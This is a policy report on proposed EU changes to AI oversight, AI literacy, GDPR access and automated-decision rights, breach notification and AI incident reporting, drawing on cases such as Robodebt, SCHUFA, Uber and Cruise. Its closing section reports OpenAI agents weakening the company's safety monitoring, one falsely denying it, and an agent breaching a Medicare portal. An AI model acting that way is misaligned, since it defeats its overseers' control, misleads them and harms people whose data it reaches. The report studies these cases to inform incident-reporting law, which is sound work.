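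How often overseers overrule an AI system therefore cannot show on its own whether oversight works. A deployer also needs to know how many of the system's errors they catch and how many of its correct results they reject.

### Checking fewer cases more carefully

Human review of every case can make decisions worse when the system is fairly accurate. In a hypothetical example, a hiring tool processes 10,000 applications and gets 5% of them wrong. A hurried reviewer catches 20% of the 500 errors and wrongly overrules 2% of the 9,500 correct results. The reviewer fixes 100 errors but creates 190 new ones.

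Now suppose the reviewer looks only at the 1,000 cases where the tool is least certain, and that these contain 300 of the errors. At the same rates, the reviewer fixes 60 errors and creates 14. The reviewer also has ten times as much time for each case. If that raised the share of errors caught to 50%, the reviewer would fix 150.

Limiting human review to uncertain cases works only if the tool can identify them. The EDPS warns that many systems cannot reliably recognise their own limits, so a deployer should also have someone review a random sample of the cases the tool does not flag. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) accepts lighter oversight for low-risk processing and asks for more formal procedures where the risk is high.

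Deployers can test the overseers too. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. An employer could similarly insert known errors into the cases its recruiters review, as long as the errors never affect a real applicant. With 100 such errors, it could estimate the recruiters' detection rate to within about ten percentage points.

An inspector could use these results as evidence of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for countering this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. They think expert testimony is currently the only workable way to prove that it occurred. Inserted errors would provide more direct evidence in clear cases, such as when a tool confuses two applicants' qualifications. They would be less useful where people disagree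 about what a fair decision would have been.

### What remains of the AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the AI Act covers far more people than the oversight duties do, because it applies to staff who use any AI system at work, even an office chatbot. The omnibus weakened it, but summaries of the final law differ on how much of the duty remains.

The amended article, which Osborne Clarke reproduces beside the old one, requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The duty is still binding, so an organisation that does nothing breaches it, as before. But organisations no longer have to aim for a "sufficient level" of literacy, so an authority will find it harder to object to a token effort, such as one short video.

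| | Article 4 before the omnibus | Article 4 now | Oversight of high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Same | Deployers of high-risk systems |
| Whose skills matter | Staff and others who operate or use AI for the organisation | Same | The people assigned to oversee the system |
| What the organisation must do | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as far as it can | Take measures to support literacy, without guaranteeing any level | Choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them |
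| Start date | 2 February 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

The change is smaller than it looks because the old duty only required organisations to ensure AI literacy "to their best extent". They must still take into account their staff's experience, the setting in which they use the AI and the people it affects.

The official reasons for the change became more modest during the negotiations. A draft preamble published by the Council of the EU called the general duty "ineffective in achieving the objective". The European Parliament and Council dropped this claim from the final preamble and wrote instead that strict obligations would not suit every type of organisation and would burden smaller companies in particular. The final wording fits the evidence better, because the Commission had not measured what staff learned.

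The old duty was never really tested either. It applied for almost 18 months, but national authorities were not due to start enforcing it until August 2026, a few days after the omnibus softened it. Some companies may have trained their staff anyway, while others may have waited.

In January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS recommended that any new duty on governments add to the existing duty on organisations, not replace it. Lawmakers largely took this approach. The Commission and member states must now help organisations comply, and the Commission must publish practical examples. Good examples could save small companies much of the cost of working out what to do.

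### Does training change how people use AI?

Training does not reliably protect people from wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnosis after adjustment. All the physicians were trained, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

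A short, specific warning can help people resist persuasion by AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a language model that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a brief warning that such models can be instructed to persuade and may present facts selectively. Their beliefs changed about half as much as those of people who had not read it, and their trust in AI generally was not significantly lower. This is strong evidence that literacy measures can change behaviour, but resisting persuasion is a different task from spotting an error in an AI system's output, such as a wrong credit score.

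Test scores are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who did a training exercise scored higher than a control group on a general AI literacy scale, but did not rate themselves significantly better at recognising AI persuasion. An employer that only quizzes its staff may therefore learn little about how they will use the system.

Practice with failures may work better than general lessons. In a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some of them to rare failures of a decision aid during training. These participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, although some still did not check enough. The study is old and very small, but its method would suit people who oversee high-risk systems. They could practise on past mistakes made by the system they will supervise.

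The evidence therefore supports specific training for overseers more than a general course for everyone who uses AI. Before the Commission publishes its practical examples, it could randomly assign companies to a warning, a general course or practice with known errors, and measure how many mistakes their staff catch.

### When a weak check shifts the blame

A human check that catches nothing could be worse than paperwork if others rely on it. In Herzberg's case, Uber, which was testing the car, turned off the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. It relied on the driver to intervene, and had earlier cut the operators in each car from two to one. US accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber for weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge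 the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The driver's inattention was a failing, but a predictable one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system they had little control over fails. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) reports an experiment that supports part of this idea. Participants considered hypothetical fatal crashes and blamed the human more than the machine if both had made an error.

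If blame falls on the overseer, the company has less reason to fix the system. Green makes a related argument about governments, which may adopt a flawed algorithm because they assume staff will catch its errors. Both effects are plausible, but researchers have not established how often companies or agencies skip other precautions because they rely on a human check. Removing a weak human check would not improve the system, and could remove the one person able to stop an obvious mistake.

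The EDPS suggests that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it made the decisions alone and organise effective oversight on that basis. After an incident, an investigator could then ask the deployer how many cases each overseer handled per hour, what information overseers had and what happened to those who overruled the system.

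## Rights to see and challenge automated decisions

If a system gets a decision wrong and its overseer misses the error, the person affected may be the only one who can notice. The GDPR gives people the right to see the data behind a decision and, for some automated decisions, to have a human reconsider the decision. Software applies the same rule to everyone, so one person who uses these rights can uncover a fault that affects thousands.

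### What people can ask for

Under Article 15, anyone can ask an organisation whether it holds data about them and get a copy. The organisation must say why it uses the data, who receives it and where it came from. It normally has one month to answer, and the first copy is free. If software alone made a decision with serious effects, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

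Article 22 of the GDPR limits when software alone may make decisions that significantly affect people. A bank can let a program reject loan applications on its own only if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. Where the bank relies on a contract or on consent, the applicant can demand human review, give their side and contest the rejection.

An applicant rejected over a debt they repaid years ago can hardly contest the decision until they learn that the bank still has the debt on file. The right of access therefore supports Article 22, as well as laws on discrimination and employment. Article 22 has a large gap because it covers only decisions that software makes alone. A bank whose staff look at each rejection can argue that the article does not apply, even though human reviewers often miss a system's errors.

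### The Uber and Ola drivers

Six Uber drivers asked the company for their data and for information about how its systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, brought a similar case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026).

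In a related case, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. A lower court accepted Uber's claim that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the appeal court disagreed for three of the four drivers. Turki reports that Uber had not heard the drivers' side and could not show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Later in 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not fully complying.

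The drivers won information, but nobody has measured whether Uber now deactivates fewer innocent drivers. The rulings do show that a court can check a company's claim of human review, which it could hardly have done if the drivers had been unable to get the records.

In another case, a complaint by a small group led to action that could benefit many more people. More than 170 French drivers complained about Uber through a human rights organisation, and the Dutch data protection authority took up the case. In January 2024 it announced a €10 million fine, partly because Uber had made it needlessly complicated for drivers to request their data. About 120,000 people were driving for Uber in Europe at the time of the violations.

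### Credit scores

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, holds data on about 68 million people. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrets, and argued that the decision was the bank's. The bank had only the score and could not explain it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, two companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting one decision between them.

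In February 2025, the Court decided what an explanation must contain, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the agency had to explain, in terms she could understand, which of her data it had used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not be. If the agency considers any of this information a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

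This kind of explanation is useful because people can act on it. A customer who learns that a previous address lowered her score can check whether she ever lived there. SCHUFA has since announced a simpler score, based on 12 criteria, that consumers can calculate themselves. The ruling may not be the only reason, since SCHUFA had faced public criticism for years.

### When people could not challenge a decision

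The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, mostly in the 2010s. It often reclaimed a full year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, which left some families with debts of tens of thousands of euros. Officials used a risk model to help choose which applications to examine, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Parents struggled to get their files, and some received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

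In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority, the lawmakers who had written the harsh rules, and the administrative courts that had upheld them for years. The government resigned the next month. Estimates at the time put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and by 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000.

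Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government accused people of having been overpaid welfare. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year, although benefits depended on income in each fortnight. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, the system would divide the A$26,000 by 26 and count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. The person then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

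The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. These rulings were not public. The department kept using averaging and did not appeal, although an appeal could have led to a public judgment. It stopped only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a federal court case over one woman's debt of around A$2,750.

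A royal commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal". Before the launch, officials had received legal advice that the method was inconsistent with the law, and the cabinet was misled about the need to change the law first. The commission also criticised the scheme for making recipients prove they owed nothing.

Neither scandal is clear evidence for Article 22, because Dutch officials usually made the final decision and Australia had no equivalent rule. Dutch parents had a legal right to their data throughout, but that right alone did not protect them. The cases are better evidence that authorities have to answer requests properly and that someone has to apply a successful challenge to everyone in the same position. If the Australian department had applied successful challenges this way in 2017, the scheme could have ended more than two years earlier.

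### The proposed changes

At present an organisation can refuse an access request, or charge for it, only if it proves that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. People do not have to say why they want their data. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a German dentist had to give a patient a free copy of their records even though the patient wanted them for a malpractice claim.

The Commission's data omnibus would also let organisations refuse an access request when someone abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A commentary on the legal site Mondaq calls the practical impact speculative, because the organisation would still have to prove the abuse, although only to a "reasonable level". EDRi (2026) considers the change a serious threat to a central tool for uncovering discrimination and unlawful profiling.

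The Commission would also loosen the test for when an automated decision is necessary for a contract. Today, a company has a weaker case for necessity if a human could make the decision equally well. Under the proposal, the company could still automate the decision.

The Council at first moved away from both ideas. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the Council's decision to drop the restructuring of Article 22. Germany then asked for the looser necessity test to return, in comments included in the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026). By May the test was back in the preamble of the Council's draft. Courts use a preamble to interpret the law, though it does not bind them as an article does.

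| | GDPR today | Commission proposal | Council draft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an organisation may refuse access | Request is manifestly unfounded or excessive | Also if the person abuses the right for purposes other than data protection | Also if the person has an abusive intention |
| Who has to prove it | The organisation | The organisation, but only to a "reasonable level" for excessive requests | The organisation |
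| Automated decision when a human could also decide | The human alternative counts against necessity | Allowed if the other conditions are met | Same as the Commission, in the preamble |

The May draft protects people better than the Commission's proposal because, under it, a worker's wish for evidence for a wage claim does not in itself show an abusive intention. But one of its examples of abuse is a request made to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". An employer could try to use this example against a worker who is suing it. The draft would also apply the new idea of excessiveness to complaints to regulators, so the same argument could block those too.

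In October, the Council agreed that unfounded or excessive requests should be easier to refuse. KIberblick notes that it is unclear from the press release how much easier. The May draft shows the Council's approach in more detail, though its wording may have changed. Parliament may resist both changes. Its June draft report largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

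How much the necessity test changes could depend on the word "automated". Under the Commission's preamble, a company that has several equally effective "automated" methods should use the least intrusive one. Germany, following a recommendation by the EDPB and EDPS, suggested deleting "automated". The company would then also have to compare its software with human review, and might have to choose human review if it worked as well and intruded less.

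The UK has already gone further on automated decisions. Its 2025 Act removed the need to show that automation is necessary for most decisions that do not use sensitive data, but kept the right to human review. The Act made smaller changes to access requests. An earlier bill would have let organisations refuse "vexatious" requests, but it lapsed in 2024, and the Act kept the old threshold for refusal. The Act does limit how far organisations must search, which reduces the cost of answering a request without letting them judge the person's motives.

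### How common is abuse?

Some people abuse access requests. In a German case, a man signed up for the newsletter of an optician, Brillen Rottler, and asked for his data 13 days later. When the optician refused, he demanded at least €1,000 in compensation. The optician said he did this systematically. In September 2025 an advocate general, who advises the Court of Justice, concluded that even a first request can be excessive if the company proves abusive intent. In an Austrian case, one person filed 77 complaints with the regulator in about 20 months. The Court ruled in January 2025 that the number alone did not make them excessive and that the regulator had to show abuse.

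These cases show that the problem exists and that current law can already deal with some of it, but not how common it is. Bitkom's *Wirtschaft will Entlastung beim Datenschutz* (2026), a survey by the German digital industry association, found that nine in ten companies want the GDPR reformed. But they complained most about documentation duties, so the survey provides little evidence about access requests.

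The research firm Gartner has put the average cost of answering a request at about $1,400, based on what companies reported, but the cost varies widely. A bakery can print one customer's order history in minutes, while an employer may have to search ten years of emails and remove other people's names from them. A limit on the search would help the employer, but a rule about motives might add work, since staff would have to investigate why somebody wants the data and defend the refusal if that person complains.

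### What the changes could do to workers

Turki reports that Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, in a study for the European Trade Union Institute, examined how four past workplace cases might have gone under the proposed rules. The cases, which included the Uber and Ola cases, had all ended in regulatory enforcement or a successful claim. They concluded that workers would find it considerably harder to prove abuses such as excessive surveillance and unfair automated decisions. An employer could refuse a request by arguing that the worker was collecting evidence for an employment dispute. The worker would then have to write a more specific request, challenge the refusal or find a lawyer to get information that the employer already has.

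The study identifies a real weakness in the Commission's wording, because the companies in these cases held nearly all the evidence. FES, a German political foundation, describes a similar case in Italy, where a platform worker used an access request to obtain information that later served as evidence in court. The worker became the first platform worker in the country to be recognised by a court as an employee. Access requests are especially useful in legal systems that have no formal procedure for making an opponent hand over documents.

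But the study is a legal thought experiment by an institute with a clear interest in workers' rights. Four successful cases cannot show how many ordinary requests employers would refuse, or how often courts would side with the employers. The argument about access is also weaker for the Council's May draft, which drops the "other purposes" test.

Uber could arguably have defended its automated fraud detection as necessary for its contracts with drivers, even if a human could have done the job. This defense would have strengthened Uber's position considerably and defeated the drivers' argument that it should not have automated the decision. But decisions that are necessary for a contract still come with a right to human review and an explanation, so the drivers would have kept their argument that Uber had failed to hear them.

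### Does low use mean low value?

Few people use these rights. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey of about 27,000 people in the EU, roughly 18% said they had used their right of access and 8% their right to a say in automated decisions. Both figures may be too high, since nobody checked the answers.

Low use may partly reflect how hard the rights are to use. A review of ten EU countries for FES found that workplace data rights are widely underenforced. Combining workers' data can help, because a single worker's file cannot show a pattern across a workforce. The European Centre's *New publication* (2025) describes a project on ride-hailing and food delivery in five countries, in which researchers combined data that workers had obtained through GDPR requests. The researchers used the data to study how platforms process workers' data and to monitor whether the platforms followed collective agreements.

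A right that few people use can still protect many others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faulty system affects 10,000 people, that one in 1,000 challenges the result and that a fifth of challenges reveal the fault. The probability that at least one person reveals it is

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.2)^10,000 ≈ 86%

If new hurdles deter nine out of ten challengers, the probability falls to about 18%. A regulator that counted requests would see them fall from ten to one and might consider the change trivial.

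The possible benefit is large compared with the cost. If the fault costs each of the 10,000 people €500, finding it early could prevent up to €5 million of harm, equal to the cost of 4,000 requests at €1,250 each. The harm is prevented only if the organisation then corrects the fault for everyone.

This reasoning does not apply to faults that affect few people. If a fault affects 50 people, the chance that anyone reveals it is only about 1%. For errors such as a stranger's debt in one person's credit file, the right protects almost nobody except those who use it.

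## Reporting of data breaches and AI incidents

The right of access helps people who already suspect a problem, but someone whose card details were stolen last week usually does not know it. Reporting laws therefore require the organisation that had the problem to tell a regulator, and sometimes the people affected, without waiting to be asked.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) describes two ways in which these laws can prevent harm. A company that will have to admit a leak, pay for thousands of letters and perhaps lose customers has a reason to secure its data better beforehand. People who learn of a leak quickly can close an account or freeze their credit file before a thief uses the data. Reports can also help regulators, as well as other companies that may have the same weakness.

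The legal scholar Fred Cate argued that notifying people of a data breach is too little if the breach causes real harm and an unnecessary cost if it doesn't. He also warned that people who receive too many notices may stop reading them. Others argued that breach notification laws were unnecessary because businesses already bear most of the cost of identity theft.

### Breach laws and identity theft in the United States

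California's breach notification law took effect in 2003, and 44 other states had followed by the end of 2009. The staggered timing let researchers compare states with a law to states without one.

In the published version of their study, Romanosky and colleagues estimate that breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. They used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from all 50 states, in half-year periods from 2002 to 2009. They adjusted for income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud, and checked that states with more identity theft had not simply passed their laws sooner. The complaints cover theft from every cause, including stolen wallets, so the effect on theft that follows a breach could be larger. But the estimate is not very stable. Adam Shostack's *Please read more carefully* reports that an earlier draft found no statistically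 significant effect.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, extended the data to 2020 and analyzed the laws' provisions separately. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states where identity theft had followed a similar path before the adoption.

| Provision of state law | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
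| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Duty to notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for notification | −9.3% |
| Duty covers encrypted data if the thief also has the key | −11.5% |
| Right of consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for breaches that the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

The last result is odd, because telling people more should not cause theft. More letters may lead more victims to complain, though Kesari thinks the evidence for this is weak. He also warns that victims report only a fraction of identity theft, and that 20 years is a short period of data for his method.

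An older study by Sullivan and Maniff, using data up to 2015, found the opposite on deadlines, encryption and low-risk breaches. But in both studies, notifying regulators and credit agencies is associated with less identity theft. The duty to tell a regulator is therefore one of the better-supported provisions, while the evidence on deadlines and thresholds is too inconsistent to rely on.

Kesari values each identity theft at $6,900, made up of a $1,300 loss and 200 hours of the victim's time. On that basis, the duty to notify a regulator would be worth about $243 million a year across the United States.

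### Do companies become more careful?

The evidence that these laws improve security is weaker. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in the misuse of data over the longer term. But *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (2024) found that companies had significantly fewer breaches after the laws, and were more likely to appoint executives specialised in IT and fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

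Breach counts cannot show whether notification laws reduce breaches, because the laws also change how many breaches companies disclose. That change in disclosure could hide a real drop in breaches in Greenwood and Vaaler's counts, but it does not explain why they found no reduction in misuse.

Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, measured a precaution directly by tracking the web server software of 213,810 companies, since old versions often have known security holes. After California's breach disclosure law, companies based there used software that was only 1.8–2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been, a difference of about ten days at the average company. The effect was larger at big companies.

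Exemptions can also give companies a reason to take precautions, as long as companies can qualify only by making their data safer. Miller and Tucker, cited by Murciano-Goroff, found that organisations encrypted more data in states where they did not have to disclose the loss of encrypted data.

Fear of losing customers may be a weak incentive. In 2014 thieves stole 56 million card numbers from the American retailer Home Depot. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a branch of Lowe's, the chain's main rival, with 114 that were farther away. Customers who wanted to punish Home Depot could do so more easily near a Lowe's. Over the following weeks, neither sales nor visits fell measurably at the stores near a Lowe's.

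The sales estimate is imprecise and does not rule out a drop of about 15%, but the figures for visits make a drop of more than about 5% unlikely. This evidence comes from one breach at one retailer, and a journalist had revealed it first. Home Depot warned investors about lawsuits and repair costs, not lost customers, so companies may fear lawsuits and repair costs more.

### What would go unreported in the EU

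The Commission wants organisations to report a data breach to regulators only if it is likely to cause a high risk, instead of whenever it might harm someone. Organisations would have 96 hours to report, up from 72. The rule for telling the people affected already uses the high-risk threshold, so they would receive as many notices as before.

The change would therefore mainly affect regulators. Kesari's result on low-risk breaches is weak support for it, because the result comes from laws whose basic purpose is to notify consumers. It is little evidence of what a regulator can do with reports of smaller breaches.

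DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026) found that regulators in the countries it covers received an average of 443 breach reports a day in the year to 27 January 2026, or about 162,000 in total, up from 363 a day the year before. The European Commission estimated in 2012 that each report costs an organisation €100–500, which would put the total for the year at €16–81 million. If half the reports fell below the new threshold, organisations would save €8–40 million a year. Each of those reports would have to prevent only €100–500 of harm to be worth filing, not counting the regulator's time.

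Many breach reports probably don't reduce harm. In Ireland in 2024, about half concerned letters or emails sent to the wrong person. Some of these errors are serious, such as when a medical file reaches an abusive former partner, but a regulator can do little about most of them. The EDPB and EDPS support both the higher reporting threshold and the longer deadline, although they oppose other parts of the omnibus. Their support is significant because they represent the authorities that would receive fewer reports.

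The national figures also suggest that organisations do not apply the current reporting threshold consistently. Spain's authority received 2,765 reports in 2025, according to apd.cat's *2,765 data breach notifications in 2025* (2026). The Dutch authority received almost 38,000 in 2024, more than 30 times as many per inhabitant. Dutch organisations are unlikely to lose data 30 times as often. The Commission's proposed EU list of high-risk situations could therefore improve reporting in some countries while reducing the total number of reports.

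The main danger of a higher threshold is that organisations judge the risk themselves, and a regulator that never receives a report cannot correct a bad judgement or notice that one company has had 40 small leaks from the same faulty software. Organisations would still have to document every breach, according to Commission slides from December 2025, so regulators could inspect a random sample of these records. If they did, the higher threshold would reduce protection only slightly.

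Extending the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours matters less. The Commission wants the extra day mainly to help small organisations and to allow for weekends, but the GDPR already lets an organisation send an incomplete report and add details later. The US deadlines Kesari studied were mostly 45 to 90 days, so his result cannot show what one extra day would do. The change would also make the rules less uniform for some companies. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important sectors, a company must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* notes that a company could still face the 24-hour deadline alongside the GDPR's 96 hours.

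### One portal or 27

A bank hit by ransomware may have to report the attack to the data protection authority, the cybersecurity authority and the financial supervisor, using a different form for each. In a survey that the Commission cites, 82% of organisations said they had to notify more than one authority about a cyber incident, and 21% had to notify five.

The Commission proposed a single EU portal, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, that would pass each report to the right authorities. The reporting duties and the recipients would stay the same. The portal would cost about €6 million to build, compared with €15 million for separate portals in all 27 member states, and authorities would save another €3–7 million a year in running costs.

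In October the Council chose national portals with an EU information point, according to The Brussels Times. The Council also wants more uniform rules for reporting across borders. A company operating in one country would save almost as much effort with a national portal as with a single EU system. A company reporting in several countries would save less, unless the portals exchange reports. Businesses warned that a single system would hold details of security weaknesses across the whole EU, a risk that national portals avoid.

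### Crash reports for automated driving

Driving automation has the best-developed system for reporting AI failures. In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated system was active in the preceding 30 seconds. The order covers both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while a human must watch the road.

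The crash reports have helped NHTSA find patterns. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into 2.4 million Teslas after identifying four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The crashes happened in different places and would have been hard to connect without national reporting.

However, the data are a poor guide to which cars are safest. The first release listed 392 crashes with driver assistance, of which 273 involved Teslas. Many Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often learn of a crash only when a customer complains. NHTSA also does not require companies to report how many miles their systems drive, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for most driver assistance systems. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, does publish its mileage. Its researchers have used that mileage to estimate that Waymo's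 cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and outsiders can check the crashes against the federal file.

The reporting duty also starts only when a company learns of a crash, so a manufacturer that collects less data has less to report. The same problem affects the reporting of data breaches and AI incidents. Requirements to keep logs and monitor a system after sale therefore support incident reporting.

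In 2025 NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. For driver assistance, they no longer have to report a crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. For driverless cars, they can leave out minor crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage. Companies must still report a crash if it kills someone or sends them to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag goes off.

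These cuts kept the duty to report and mostly removed less severe cases. Dropping towing cases is the most questionable cut, because a car that drives into a ditch without setting off an airbag may have the same fault as one that later kills someone. No study appears to have measured whether either version of the order reduces crashes.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres).

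The public learned of the collision immediately but not of the dragging, which Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out. California's vehicle regulator said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

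On 24 October, California's regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The company took its driverless cars off the road and recalled the software in all 950 of them. It later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports, and another $500,000 after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

Video and contact between agencies revealed the most important fact in this case, not the reporting duty. But the duty gave authorities a written account to compare with the video and made the omission punishable. Under the looser order, Cruise would still have had to report the crash, but would have had four more days to do so. A longer deadline might produce a more complete report or give a company more time to decide what to leave out.

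### What AI incident databases count

For most other kinds of AI, the public record of incidents comes from the news. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project started in 2020, collects reports that people submit, mostly press articles, and its editors group those about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify incidents in news coverage worldwide. The software can cover far more articles than the database's editors can, but it may misclassify articles that editors could check more carefully.

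Both databases depend on what journalists notice and find interesting. A deepfake of a politician will probably appear in both, but a hiring tool that wrongly rejects one in 20 older applicants may appear in neither, because no applicant can see the pattern. The databases are therefore least informative about many of the uses the AI Act treats as high-risk.

Neither database records how often people use AI systems. Stanford University's AI Index, which relies on the AI Incident Database, reported 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 100 million to 300 million between November 2023 and December 2024, so incidents per weekly ChatGPT user fell by about half. But many incidents didn't involve ChatGPT, so neither the rise in incidents nor the fall in that rate shows whether AI became safer.

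The databases are more useful as collections of examples. A hospital that plans to buy a transcription tool can look up how such tools have failed elsewhere and test for the same faults. Repeated stories about one event don't interfere with this use, and the hospital doesn't need to know the error rate to learn what to check.

### The new duties to report AI incidents

Lawmakers in the EU and California have added duties that do not depend on the press.

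| Rule | Who reports to whom | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches |
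| AI Act, riskiest general-purpose models | Developers to the AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; the voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days |
| SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models to California's emergency services office | Critical safety incidents, including some cases of theft, loss of control and deception | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

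Article 73 depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, so in practice it will not apply before December 2027. It requires providers to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner if they establish that their system probably caused the harm.

This should work reasonably well for a sudden event such as a power cut. Discrimination is harder to report, since a biased hiring tool may break the law for years without any single event that looks like an incident. The employer, not the provider, usually has the data that would reveal the bias. The Act requires deployers, such as the employer here, to tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents they identify, but a deployer won't identify discrimination if it never compares its results by age or sex.

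SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. The theft of a model or a loss of control over it counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the developer is the first to judge. The public will not see individual reports, but from 2027 California's emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary each year. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the large developers it applies to.

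### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's disclosures show what a company may report when it largely decides for itself. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Journalists could not easily have found these cases, and other developers can test their own agents for the same behaviour.

Four days later, ABC News reported on two more cases, in which OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Under SB 53, the duty to report such a case could depend on the explanation, because a developer that considers the behaviour benign can conclude that it does not show a higher risk of catastrophe. A duty to report any real attempt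 to disable monitoring would be easier to apply, and developers could report an attempt before they had explained it.

The Australian case shows the risk of delay. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". If the agent used a weakness that others could find, attackers had about three more months to exploit it.

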